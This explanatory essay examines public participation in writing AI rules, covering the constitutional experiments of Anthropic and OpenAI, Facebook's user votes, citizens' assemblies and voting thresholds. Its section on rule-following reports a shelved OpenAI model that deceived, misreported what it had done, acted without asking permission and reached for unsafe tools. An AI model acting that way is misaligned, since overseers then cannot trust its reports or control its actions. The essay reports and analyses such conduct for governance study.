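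Finally, the researchers reworded every statement as an instruction to choose between responses, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This weakens constraints. For example, one statement was that the AI should never provide information unless it is very confident that the information is valid. Under the reworded principle, the grader only has to prefer the response less likely to contain information the AI is unsure of, even if both contain some.

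### What the public added and what dropped out

The researchers estimated that the public constitution shared roughly half its ideas with Anthropic's. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints the two texts together. The last 15 of Anthropic's 58 principles are about whether a response suggests ambition, self-interest, a sense of identity or danger to humanity. Only about three of the public's 75 principles are of this kind, partly because the researchers had combined several public statements about AI ruling or eradicating humans.

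Some of the overlap came from the researchers. They started the vote with 21 statements of their own as examples for participants, seven of them adapted from Anthropic's constitution. At least nine of the 21 appear in the public constitution, alone or merged with other statements, and five of those nine are among the seven from Anthropic. One is the principle on freedom, equality and protection against discrimination, which Anthropic gives as an example of the public's agreement with its text. Participants supported these statements by large majorities, so their inclusion is legitimate, but agreeing with a statement doesn't show that they would have thought of it. The principle on disability is better evidence of an independent contribution, because none of the 21 starting statements mentioned disability.

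On the median statement, agreement and disagreement were 75 percentage points apart. Participants overwhelmingly rejected proposals that AI should have emotions or be an ordained minister. They divided most clearly over two statements written by the researchers, one putting the common good above individual preferences and rights, and the other putting individual liberty and responsibility above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the constitution doesn't mention the conflict. It will still arise when people use a model, for example when a user asks for help avoiding a vaccination requirement.

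Other conflicts remain in the text. One principle favours the response most likely to go along with a conversation "without filter", while another forbids advice on unlawful acts. As in other clause-by-clause votes, nobody had to reconcile such conflicts, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left these tradeoffs to the model.

### How the two models differed

Anthropic trained two small models with the same data and settings, one on the public constitution and the other on Anthropic's standard constitution. The table compares the public model with the standard one. The last two rows are Elo ratings, which are calculated from people's choices between models, much as chess ratings are calculated from games. An existing version of Claude is set at zero.

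| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

Huang and colleagues call the gap in harmlessness only just significant, while Anthropic's post reports no significant difference. The gap is small either way, since a 22-point lead means that people would choose the standard model about 53% of the time.

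The most favourable result came from a test of social bias, which measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't include enough information to answer it. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, including disability, age and religion. Anthropic considers the difference clear but small. The public model did better than the existing version of Claude in only six of the nine categories.

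The public model's answers to opinion surveys also matched Americans' answers less closely than the standard model's did, by two to three points across the whole political spectrum. The researchers think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often. It may still represent the public, since people who want a chatbot to be impartial are not asking it to share their politics.

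The researchers also wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models, so their examples aren't typical conversations. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model declined to take a view. But the public model also refused to write a very scary story about death, apparently because of the principle "Choose the response that is least scary". Whoever proposed that principle may well have been thinking of menacing AI rather than scary fiction. When asked if it could learn new things, the public model claimed that it was continuously improving, which fitted a principle about learning from mistakes but conflicted with several about honesty. The standard model more accurately replied that conversations didn't change what it knew.

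No test directly measured whether either model followed its constitution. Staff also made at least one decision that may have mattered more than any single principle. Early versions of the models answered "hey" by apologising for their harmful behaviour, and the team fixed this by giving less weight to the training data on harmlessness. Participants had no say in that weighting. In their joint post, the Collective Intelligence Project's staff and Anthropic doubted that the experiment could have worked without close help from the people who had invented the training method. A public body repeating it would therefore probably depend on Anthropic too.

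### Claude's constitution of January 2026

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) hoped that AI companies would build such processes into their main models. Anthropic took at least one step in that direction. In its March 2024 model card for Claude 3, it reported adding a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a 79-page document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It explains what the company wants Claude to value and why, and generally favors teaching Claude good judgment over giving it strict rules. Its lead authors are Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, and the other named authors are Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Holden Karnofsky and "several Claude models". They thank Anthropic staff and external reviewers in the acknowledgements. The document describes itself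 as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude, and it did not need approval by public vote.

In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review's online edition, Abiri (2026) points out that the new constitution doesn't mention the 2023 experiment. He argues that Anthropic's researchers showed that public input was workable and that the company then ignored the evidence. The disability principle is a small exception to this. Abiri also treats an overlap of about 50% as a divergence of 50%, which overstates the disagreement because many of the public's additional principles, such as preferring the most creative response, were just missing from Anthropic's text.

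The change of format would make the 2023 method hard to repeat. People can vote on "AI should be respectful" in a few seconds, but not on a long argument about when honesty should give way to kindness. To write a text like this, the public would need something closer to a citizens' assembly, with time to read drafts and settle conflicts between them. Even then, the text's authority would be limited, because the constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and Askell and colleagues note that some specialised ones don't fully fit it.

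### OpenAI's grants and its survey

OpenAI began by funding outside experiments in democratic input, offering ten grants of $100,000 each in May 2023. The recipients included the *Generative Social Choice* team and a project involving vTaiwan. The Decoder reports that the company then formed a Collective Alignment team to collect public feedback and build it into its systems. The grants led to prototypes and a permanent team, but gave none of the ten projects authority over OpenAI's models.

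OpenAI's constitution for its models is called the *Model Spec*. When OpenAI published a new version in February 2025, it said that pilot studies with around 1,000 people had influenced some of the wording. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a larger exercise that followed in August. The participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and all could read English. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different answers, but didn't read the Model Spec itself.

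1. For each prompt, OpenAI prepared four responses. Three represented different opinions about the best way to answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth.
2. The participant ranked the four and explained the ranking.
3. OpenAI gave its model GPT-5 Thinking the Model Spec and told it to rank the same four responses as the Spec required.
4. Researchers looked for places where people and the model disagreed, and turned these into proposed changes to the Spec.

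On average, the participants and the model agreed about 80% of the time. The natural way to measure agreement between two such rankings is the share of pairs they put in the same order. Four responses make six pairs. If a participant ranks the responses A, B, C, D and the model ranks them B, A, C, D, they disagree only about A and B, so they agree on five of six pairs, or 83%. A random ranking would agree on half the pairs on average, so 80% is 30 points better than chance. If agreement instead meant having the same first choice, chance would be 25%.

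Very different patterns of disagreement could produce the same 80% average. Everyone might agree with the Spec on most pairs and object to a few, or four fifths of people might agree with it on every pair while the remaining fifth want the opposite every time. If the truth is closer to the first case, the Spec needs minor corrections, but if it is closer to the second, a minority has good reason to feel ignored.

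The figure also doesn't show how much of the agreement was due to the Spec. OpenAI warns that it had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so the model might have predicted many of the participants' choices without the Spec. The same model's ranking with no Spec would be a better baseline than chance.

Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most of the disagreement was about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

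### What OpenAI changed and what it refused

The company tried two methods of writing proposals. In one, a reasoning model analyzed the disagreements, suggested new wording for the Spec and kept the wording that brought the ranking model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read participants' responses and drafted changes, then had a model check whether the participants' written explanations supported those changes. The researcher noticed that participants cared about indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed, but a researcher can't read the comments of a million people.

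Proposals then went through internal review. Two websites, OwnYourAI and LLMBase, describe some of the decisions.

| Subject | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Adopted: the Spec would state that the permission covers any topic, politician, party or campaign | The old wording was ambiguous |
| Political content tailored to particular audiences | Not adopted, despite substantial support | It could enable individual targeting on a large scale |
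| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred, despite support | It needed more research and product development |

The change on political content clarified an existing permission, while the other two would have relaxed restrictions. OpenAI distinguishes clarifications from changes of principle and says that proposals affecting the Spec's higher-ranking rules are less likely to succeed. The participants never saw or approved the final proposals, and OpenAI acknowledges that only asking them directly could show whether the researchers had understood them correctly.

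OpenAI's later decisions on erotica illustrate why agreement with the public isn't the same as public influence. In October 2025, less than two months after OpenAI deferred the request, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would allow erotica for adults. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes his defence of the decision. *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (Axios, 2026) connects the announcement with reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT, and reports that OpenAI had since retreated from the plan. Testing had run into technical problems, and the company wanted to concentrate on business customers. Participants' preferences may have played some part, but commercial motives could explain both the announcement, which matched those preferences, and the retreat, which didn't.

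OpenAI has been more consistent on political targeting. One of its help pages prohibits individualised or segmented campaign messages for distribution, even if a person checks each one before it goes out.

### Applying the five tests

Anthropic's sample represented its chosen population better than OpenAI's represented its own, except that Anthropic required participants to already follow AI. OpenAI's sample covered 19 countries, but much more thinly. The United States has about 4% of the world's people but supplied about a third of the participants, leaving an average of around 37 people for each of the other 18 countries. That is too few to show what people in any of those countries want. A simple random sample of 37 people has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

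Both exercises have trouble with coherence. Anthropic's participants voted on principles, but their votes didn't settle what the model should do when those principles conflicted. OpenAI's participants voted on individual responses, so the researchers had to infer the principles behind them, and more than one principle can fit the same choices. For example, people who prefer a blunt dismissal of astrology may think chatbots should always correct false beliefs, or they may only think astrology is harmless enough to laugh at.

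Participants had little opportunity to manipulate either process. The organisers recruited the samples, and participants couldn't know which statements or responses would affect the outcome. The organisers had much more influence, through the starting statements, the prompts, the merging and the cutoff. Both companies published their data, so critics can at least see what a different cutoff or interpretation would have produced. The risk of manipulation by participants would grow if a vote became binding. At Anthropic's cutoff, if slightly more than 28% of one opinion group withheld their agreement, they could block a statement that everyone in the other group supported.

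Neither company tested transfer, meaning whether everyone else would accept the resulting rules, so these exercises show only the choices of about a thousand people. Anthropic could have shown both constitutions, unlabeled, to another thousand Americans and asked which they would rather have a chatbot follow. The closest it came was its comparison of the two models, in which people hardly preferred either. OpenAI could have shown a new sample its proposed changes and the arguments its reviewers considered.

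Each exercise had some effect on a company document. OpenAI also disclosed requests it had turned down and explained why, which is more than Meta has done for its deliberative forums. But neither company had promised beforehand to adopt anything, so both could keep decisions that the participants opposed.

### Who should have the last word

Abiri argues that publishing a constitution makes a company transparent but doesn't give it democratic authority. Claude operates in dozens of countries, but staff in San Francisco chose its values, and the people affected by those values can't remove the staff who chose them. He also doubts that voluntary principles last once they become expensive. His example is advertising in AI products, which Altman called a last resort in 2024 and OpenAI announced in January 2026.

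The companies' case rests on safety, law and what participants can see. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides the rules into defaults, which users or developers can change, and hard rules, which they can't. The hard rules mainly concern catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, breaking the law and attempts to undermine the order of priority among instructions. A survey can't make an illegal act legal, and a sample of users can't consent to a risk on behalf of everyone else the act might harm. Askell and colleagues similarly place human oversight of AI above Claude's other values, because training is imperfect and people need to be able to correct a model whose values turn out to be harmful.

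Participants also lacked information that the reviewers had. Someone ranking a persuasive message written for young voters sees one message, while OpenAI has to consider a campaign ordering ten million. OpenAI notes that people judged erotica without having to weigh children's safety or users' emotional dependence on a chatbot. This is a fair objection to adopting the rankings directly, but it is partly a criticism of the survey's design, because OpenAI chose to show people isolated responses. It could have explained the risks and asked again, as a deliberative poll would, and some participants might have changed their minds.

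These arguments justify a company veto over some rules better than they justify company control of all of them. Whether a chatbot should criticise astrology, or how far it should avoid giving opinions, seldom involves catastrophe or crime. A company could let the public decide such questions and keep its veto for the rest. OpenAI's distinction between defaults and hard rules already provides a rough boundary. But users can change most defaults themselves, so a public vote matters least for those and most for rules that protect people outside the conversation, such as voters a campaign wants to target. Companies also have the strongest reasons to keep control of those rules.

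The veto would also need some outside check. The Model Spec's goals include maintaining OpenAI's "license to operate" as well as preventing serious harm. A company that judges both can describe a commercial decision as a safety decision, and outsiders often couldn't tell the difference. Currently, anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. OpenAI cites collective alignment as one of the ways it considers public feedback, but that group includes no members of the public.

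Abiri wants public institutions to hold the authority instead, and cites a dispute over military use. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department designated it a supply chain risk. Claude's constitution played no part because it doesn't govern military deployments. The only limits were in a contract. Abiri concludes that such questions belong to legislatures, treaties and democratic publics rather than to the conscience of one chief executive.

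He is right that a contract is a weak safeguard. But the dispute also raises a problem for his argument, because the body pressing for fewer restrictions was part of an elected government. Moving authority from companies to public institutions wouldn't by itself have kept the two limits in place. That would have depended on which institution held the authority and whether it had to follow what the public wanted.

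## Facebook's user votes and proposals to give the public binding power over AI

Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the public without promising to adopt the results, but Facebook once made such a promise. In February 2009 it introduced terms of service that seemed to give it permanent rights over users' photos and messages. After an outcry, it let users vote on replacement terms. It also promised a vote on any later change that drew more than 7,000 comments, and the result would be binding if more than 30% of active registered users took part.

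None of the three votes came close to the required turnout. The turnout figures for the first two come from the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) and Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012). The audited count for the third comes from *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012) by Schrage, Facebook's head of communications.

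| Vote | Votes cast | Turnout | Votes needed | In favour of the new terms | Facebook's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Over 600,000 | 0.32% | About 60 million | About 75% | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 0.04% | About 270 million | 13% | Adopted them |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | Under 0.07% | About 300 million | 12% | Adopted them |

In 2009 Facebook waived the turnout threshold and treated the result as valid. ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* reports that the company also planned to consider a lower threshold for future votes. Facebook never introduced one. Because the threshold was a share of users, the number of votes needed grew fivefold in under four years, while the number cast barely changed.

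The December 2012 vote was partly about whether users would keep the right to vote, which the old documents gave them, according to ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along with Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012). Users had one week to reach the threshold of 300 million ballots. eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper* reports that a privacy group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, objected to the deadline and the threshold. Although 88% of voters wanted to keep the old documents, Facebook adopted the new ones and ended user votes, having followed the voters only when they agreed with it. Schrage did say that users' comments and talks with regulators had led to some clarifications on privacy and data sharing.

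Turnout requirements usually protect existing rules, because a change fails if too few people vote. Facebook's did the opposite, because low turnout left the company free to adopt its own proposal. This gave supporters of the proposal a reason not to vote. Suppose that, out of a billion users, 280 million vote against a change and 30 million vote for it. Turnout is 31%, so the vote is binding and the change fails. If the 30 million supporters don't vote, turnout is 28%, so the vote isn't binding and the company can make the change.

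Without the requirement, fewer than 700,000 self-selected people would have decided for a billion. More recent proposals mostly avoid this problem by choosing voters by lottery.

### Six levels of public power

In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Aviv Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale for how much of a decision an organisation has handed to the public. They based it partly on the levels of automation used for self-driving cars.

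| Level | What the public process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A company writes its own rules on persuasion by AI |
| 1 | Gives advice, which the company interprets as it likes | Anthropic's 2023 experiment; Meta's forums |
| 2 | Produces a finished rule, which takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure set in advance | – |
| 3 | Produces a rule that the company can't veto, provided it is feasible and within the agreed subject | – |
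| 4 | Starts automatically when a stated condition occurs, and binds the company | Rulings by Meta's Oversight Board on individual posts |
| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes run | – |

Facebook's votes were at level 4 on paper, because comments could trigger a binding vote, but the turnout requirement kept them at level 1 in practice. The company sets the agenda at levels 1 to 3. At level 4, it agrees beforehand on the subject and the trigger. The public controls the agenda and the procedure for amending the rules only at level 5. A company can use different levels for different decisions, or let a rule bind it for a fixed period, such as two years.

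A process can reach a high level without being democratic. Meta's Oversight Board reaches level 4 for individual posts, but its members don't represent the public. *Democratic AI is Possible* also warns against binding a company to a badly made decision, so it assesses the quality of the process separately. One of its questions is whether the company can bind itself, legally and technically. Facebook's promise failed this test because it was part of a document that Facebook could rewrite, and Facebook removed it by following its own amendment procedure.

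### A council that chooses constitutions

An outside body could bind a developer more firmly if it controlled something the developer wanted. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes using US government contracts this way, through a People's AI Constitution Council.

1. A lottery selects a representative group of 100 Americans for two-year terms. They begin with a three-month briefing on AI.
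2. AI companies and research organisations submit model constitutions. Members of the public can also submit one if they collect 100,000 electronic signatures.
3. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) checks the submissions for missing parts and undue risks.
4. The Council selects three constitutions. It doesn't write any of them.
5. Developers who want federal contracts must train the models they supply on one of the three.

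The three constitutions last for two years, after which the next Council can keep, amend or replace them. If changes in the technology make one of them outdated sooner, CAISI can reconvene the Council and suggest amendments.

People who submit constitutions would therefore set most of the agenda, and CAISI would have a good deal of influence through the briefing and its assessments. The Council would also need a fair rule for choosing three texts. If it picked the three with the most approvals, a bloc of 51 members could choose all of them. Under a proportional rule such as equal shares, any 34 members who agreed on a text could secure one of the three places.

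Offering three constitutions allows for disagreement, but it weakens the Council's control over developers. If two of the texts prohibit tailored political messages and the third permits them, a developer who wants to sell such messages will choose the third. Only the rules that all three share bind every contractor. Frazier expects that few companies would give up federal contracts and that other large customers would come to prefer the same standards. But developers could train other models on different rules, so government employees might use a stricter version than the public does.

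### A global assembly

A council of Americans can't represent the billions of other people whom AI affects. The nearest thing to a trial of a worldwide body is the Global Assembly of 2021, which brought together 100 people to discuss the climate and ecological crisis around the time of the COP26 climate summit. Organisers picked 100 points on the map at random, with populous areas more likely to be picked. Local community groups found candidates near each point, and a second lottery chose the members from among them. That December, the assembly's declaration was published, though no government had agreed to be bound by it. It endorsed the Paris Agreement and called for making severe environmental destruction an international crime.

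A second assembly of 105 members from 60 countries and territories met online from January to March 2026 and deliberated for 42 hours (Global Assembly, *22 Calls to Action*). Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, had reported plans for a permanent assembly to begin discussing AI in early 2026, but this one discussed food and climate change. These assemblies show that a worldwide lottery and discussion across many languages are practical, but not that a government or company would obey the results. A lottery of 100 people can also easily include no one from a country the size of Germany.

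*How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (Landemore, August 2026) proposes a global constitution for AI, to be written in three stages. First, AI models would question people around the world through existing chatbot services and produce a draft within months. Groups of people would then discuss and correct the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies, ideally with referendums, would send their conclusions to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the text. AI companies would have a large part in setting the initial agenda, but Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly.

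She compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face consequences for ignoring. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or favourable supplies of chips. This would work only if the countries that control the chips enforced it, and they include some of those the constitution most needs to restrain. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies more modestly asks international bodies to create "docking points", formal opportunities to hear and consider what assemblies conclude, which is level 1 on Ovadya's scale.

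### Why a high threshold stops cycles

If one of these bodies did have binding power, its majorities could still form a Condorcet cycle. A sufficiently high threshold prevents this.

Suppose a group replaces one option with another only if more than two thirds of its members prefer the change. With three options, a cycle requires more than two thirds to prefer A to B, more than two thirds to prefer B to C, and more than two thirds to prefer C to A, so the three shares must add up to more than 2. But anyone with a consistent ranking who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, so each person can count towards at most two of the shares. The three shares therefore can't add up to more than 2, and a cycle is impossible.

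A threshold of exactly two thirds isn't enough, because each majority in the town board's cycle was exactly that size.

The argument extends to any number of options. In a cycle of k options, each person can hold at most k − 1 of the k preferences, so at least one preference has the support of no more than (k − 1)/k of the group. With m options, no cycle can be longer than m, so a threshold above (m − 1)/m rules out all cycles. Any lower threshold can allow one, because if m voters rank the m options in the same circular order, each starting from a different option, every preference in the cycle has the support of exactly (m − 1)/m of the voters.

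The formula requires a simple majority for two options, more than 80% for five, and more than 90% for ten. But in 1988 the economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff showed that 64% is enough, however many dimensions the options have, if voters prefer options closer to their favourite and those favourites aren't split into separate camps.

### Are constraints easier to decide than goals?

The formula supports the claim that constraints are easier to decide than goals. A yes-or-no vote on one constraint needs only a simple majority, while a goal that ranks ten outcomes would need majorities above 90% to give the same guarantee.

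Prohibitions are also less likely to conflict for an AI model than for a government, which has to pay its bills no matter what voters forbid. A model can usually refuse a request, so it can obey any number of prohibitions at once unless another rule requires it to act.

These advantages shrink once the rules become more detailed. The public might have to choose between letting a model report users who describe crimes, forbidding it, and forbidding it except in emergencies. Even a single constraint with three possible wordings can produce a cycle. A duty to warn someone in danger can also conflict with a ban on revealing what another user said. Refusing can do harm too. Joe Carlsmith, a lead author of Claude's constitution, pointed out in a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026 that if AI systems did most of the economy's work, they could shut down institutions by refusing to work.

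He also explained, speaking for himself, that Anthropic gives Claude few absolute prohibitions and limits them to flagrant cases, such as giving significant help to someone building a biological weapon. The claim that constraints are easier to decide is most convincing for rules like these and much less convincing for the everyday rules people disagree about.

### Who sets the status quo

High thresholds prevent cycles by making change difficult, which benefits whoever wrote the existing rules. Suppose the public is evenly divided over whether a chatbot may write political messages tailored to particular voters, and changing the rule takes more than two thirds of the vote. Whichever rule the developer wrote into its first constitution then stays in force. In a council of 100, 34 members could keep the rule even if the other 66 wanted to change it. British Columbia kept its voting system in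 2005 for the same reason, although 57.7% of voters wanted to replace it.

If every rule expires after two years, the advantage passes to people who want no rule, since they only need to prevent a renewal. Another option is to require a simple majority to add a safety constraint and two thirds to remove one. This openly favours caution, which may be reasonable when mistakes are hard to reverse. But somebody has to decide which rules count as safety constraints, and a company could apply the label to rules it merely found convenient. Alternatively, a panel chosen by lottery could approve the first set of rules, so that the developer's preferences would not become the default.

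### People outside the electorate, speed and capture

Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for handing over a decision is strongest when the decision greatly affects third parties who can't reasonably avoid its effects. Such people often have no vote. Facebook's voters were its users, and Frazier's Council would consist of Americans. Carlsmith trusts elected governments more than focus groups to express the public will, but accepts that even full control by American democracy would leave out most of those affected. A global assembly would include some of them, though Lafont's objection to blind deference would apply to almost everyone on Earth.

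Including more people usually takes more time. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Global Civic Assembly to deliberate on food systems and climate change*, the location lottery for the second global assembly took place in September 2025, about six months before the assembly's last session. A company can release new models before such an assembly finishes. *Democratic AI is Possible* argues that democratic processes needn't be slow if people invest in better ones, and that companies can act faster than legislatures.

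Landemore's first stage is an attempt at this, but she acknowledges that speed has drawbacks. The participants might not be representative, and a recent comparison by The Economist found that AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the average respondent in any of 88 countries. If such models summarised the world's opinions, their own values might replace some of those opinions. A sensible compromise would be for the public to decide the lasting principles and a specialist body to update the technical details, with disputed updates going back to the public.

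That specialist body then becomes a target for capture. Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, observe that a president can pack the commission that organises a lottery, even though nobody can pack the lottery itself. They would protect the commission by limiting each party to a bare majority of seats, staggering six-year terms and allowing removal only for cause, as Congress did with the US Sentencing Commission. These rules make a sudden takeover harder but do less to prevent gradual influence from AI companies, whose experts the commission would probably need.

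### Whether models follow the rules

A binding vote on a text doesn't guarantee that a model will behave as the text requires. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

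Almost any public would vote for honesty and for asking permission, and OpenAI wanted both, but it couldn't train the model to meet its own standard. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, on one difficulty, which is that a model that stays strictly within its permissions may give up too easily when a task becomes hard. Voters could say whether overstepping permissions or giving up too easily is worse, but that wouldn't give engineers a reliable way to avoid both.

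The case suggests that the public should make rules for developers as well as for models. A developer may be unable to ensure that its model never deceives users, but it can always obey a rule against releasing a model that fails a specified test for deception. OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard, and stopped the release voluntarily. For such a rule to bind a less cautious company, somebody else would have to run the tests and set the standard. The rule would also have to cover models that companies use internally, since Mint reports that many of the known security incidents involved models that OpenAI had never intended to release.

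Tests are harder to write when the rules call for judgement. Claude's constitution often tells the model to weigh several considerations, and Carlsmith says that in many cases readers can't predict from the text what Claude will do. Frazier and Reddie propose instead that panels chosen by lottery study hypothetical cases and give their decisions and reasons. Models would face the same cases, and government agencies would favour the models whose decisions and reasons were closest to the panel's. Keeping the cases secret until the test would make it harder for developers to train for them. But Frazier and Reddie acknowledge that a model could score well by copying the public's mistakes, and that on polarised questions such as abortion there is no single public judgement to match.

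If the public amended Claude's constitution, the model would stay the same until Anthropic retrained it, and perhaps even afterwards. Anthropic tries to have Claude absorb the constitution's values rather than consult the document before each decision. Carlsmith compares this to an upbringing, since adults don't automatically change their values when their parents do. A model that simply obeyed the current text would be easier to change by amendment, but it would also obey a terrible instruction if someone managed to insert one.

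### Agreement that nobody has actually reached

Some theorists would base an AI system's rules on what people would agree to under better conditions rather than on votes. In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that AI developers need principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, and don't need to discover the one true morality. One method he considered is John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy in society.

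Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 2,508 people, published in 2023. Participants belonged to a group in which some members were better placed than others, and chose a principle for the group's AI assistant, either to increase the group's total gain or to help the worst-off. People who didn't know their own position chose to help the worst-off more often than people who did. They were also more likely to keep their choice after learning how it would affect them.

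This is useful evidence that the veil reduces self-interest. But the game was much simpler than a society, and the veil doesn't determine which principle is right. Suppose one rule gives four people benefits of 10, 10, 10 and 2, and another gives each of them 6. Harsanyi thought that a person with an equal chance of being any of the four should choose the first rule, because its average of 8 is higher. Rawls thought that people should protect themselves against the worst position, so they should choose the second.

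In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made the more ambitious proposal that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought better and were more like the people they wish to be, to the extent that those wishes agree. Such a system would avoid locking in today's prejudices and would give the AI a goal rather than only a list of prohibitions.

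However, to compute the answer, the designers must still decide whose wishes to start from, which changes count as improvements, and how much agreement is enough. If 70% of the improved people would want one thing and 30% another, the designers need an aggregation rule, and every rule described so far has faults. Pew could at least compare its digital twins with real people, but no one could check this result by asking the improved people, because they don't exist.

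A far more capable AI might predict us much better than Pew's twins did, but the people it governed would have to trust its prediction of what they would have wanted. They could reasonably accept such a prediction as a proposal, along with the reasons that were supposed to persuade them, and then vote on it.
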